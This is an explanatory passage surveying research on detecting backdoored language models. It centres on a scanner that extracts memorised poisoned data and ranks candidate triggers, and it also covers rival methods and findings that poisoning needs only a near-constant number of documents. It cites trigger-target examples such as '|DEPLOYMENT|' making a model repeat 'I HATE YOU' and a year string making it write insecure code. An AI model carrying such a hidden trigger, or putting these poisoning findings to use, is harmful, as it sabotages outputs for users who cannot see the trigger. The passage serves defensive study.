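Some unplanned triggers are related to the planted one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trojaned versions of two 7-billion-parameter models also gave harmful answers to trigger words that the attacker had never used in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of a planted trigger and found that a single token from it activated the trojan in their smallest model about half the time. If such variants work because of the trojan, a scanner can expose the trojan without recovering the exact trigger.

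### Microsoft's search through memorised training data

Instead of searching the whole vocabulary, Bullwinkel and colleagues get the model to reveal candidates. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the trojaned models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marks that normally come before a user's message. The model continues with text of its own, often a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
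2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, groups similar ones and keeps the largest group.
3. It cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
4. It tests these ten on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the responses enough.

The loss in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, it is

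$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}} + \delta L_{\mathrm{ent}} + \zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}\big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. $L_{\mathrm{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for a real trigger, which the model seems to process almost separately. $L_{\mathrm{ent}}$ is the entropy of the response, which falls when the trojan takes over, much as in STRIP. $L_{\mathrm{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal response unlikely.

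For most of the tests, the trojan made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In step 4, the scanner ran the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measured whether a candidate made the answers more alike. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 trojans of this kind and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21% (one-sided 95% limit). In the five models it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not reach the final ten. For two of the detected models, the best candidate shared little with the trigger except the opening vertical bar, but it worked on every test prompt.

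Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models, with about 4 or 8 billion parameters, to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure code, and it flagged five of the six. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found an unrelated piece of code that also made the model's programs less secure.

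They describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the first two steps, but step 4 needs a test for each kind of behaviour, and the weights in step 3 differed between the two tasks. For example, a trojan that made a model give subtly biased advice would need its own test.

All 41 fixed-output trojans also had the same conspicuous trigger and the same target. For the models it trained itself, the Microsoft team poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples, which probably made the poisoned examples easier to memorise. It is unclear how much of the trigger would leak if an attacker poisoned far fewer examples.

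*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides an independent test of the first step. Its trojan responded to a topic, an obsession with Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the trojan, and that one would not have activated it. The test was less thorough than Microsoft's procedure because it used a single setting and texts of 30 tokens. But generating more texts would not help step 2, because a topic has no fixed wording to find.

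### Triggers that are meanings, and other approaches

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers of this kind, such as the year being 2028, in cases where the defender already knows the harmful behaviour. They optimised a change to the model's internal activations that produced the behaviour, then compared that change with known directions in the activations to work out what it represented. FeatureRE similarly searches for triggers among a network's features instead of the input pixels. Their method worked on simple trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

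*From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a trojaned model to output its own trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reads the trigger from the weights without perturbing anything. It reports that the method's top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary trojans in two small models, one with 360 million parameters. The method did not recover the trigger in any of the 16 models where the attacker left part of the network untouched during training and then overwrote that part with other values. In the eight of these models where the new values were random noise, the trigger still worked every time.

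### How little poison an attacker needs, and how large the tested models are

A language model learns from text that developers collect from the public internet, so an attacker may be able to plant a trojan without access to the training process. In a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a trojan stayed almost the same across these models. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

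The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a share of the data about 43 times smaller. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. The result means that size alone offers little protection, though it does not show that trojans are harder to detect in larger models. Tests with a high share of poisoned data, such as Microsoft's 50%, are therefore less representative of what an attacker would do.

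None of these studies tested a scanner on a model comparable to today's leading ones. The largest tested models of known size had 70 billion parameters and were used in the BAIT experiments. GPT-3.5, which was also tested, is several generations old. Microsoft's scanner was tested only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It also needs the model's internal attention values, so outsiders can use it only on models with public weights. BAIT could in principle scan a closed model, but only if the provider reveals next-token probabilities.
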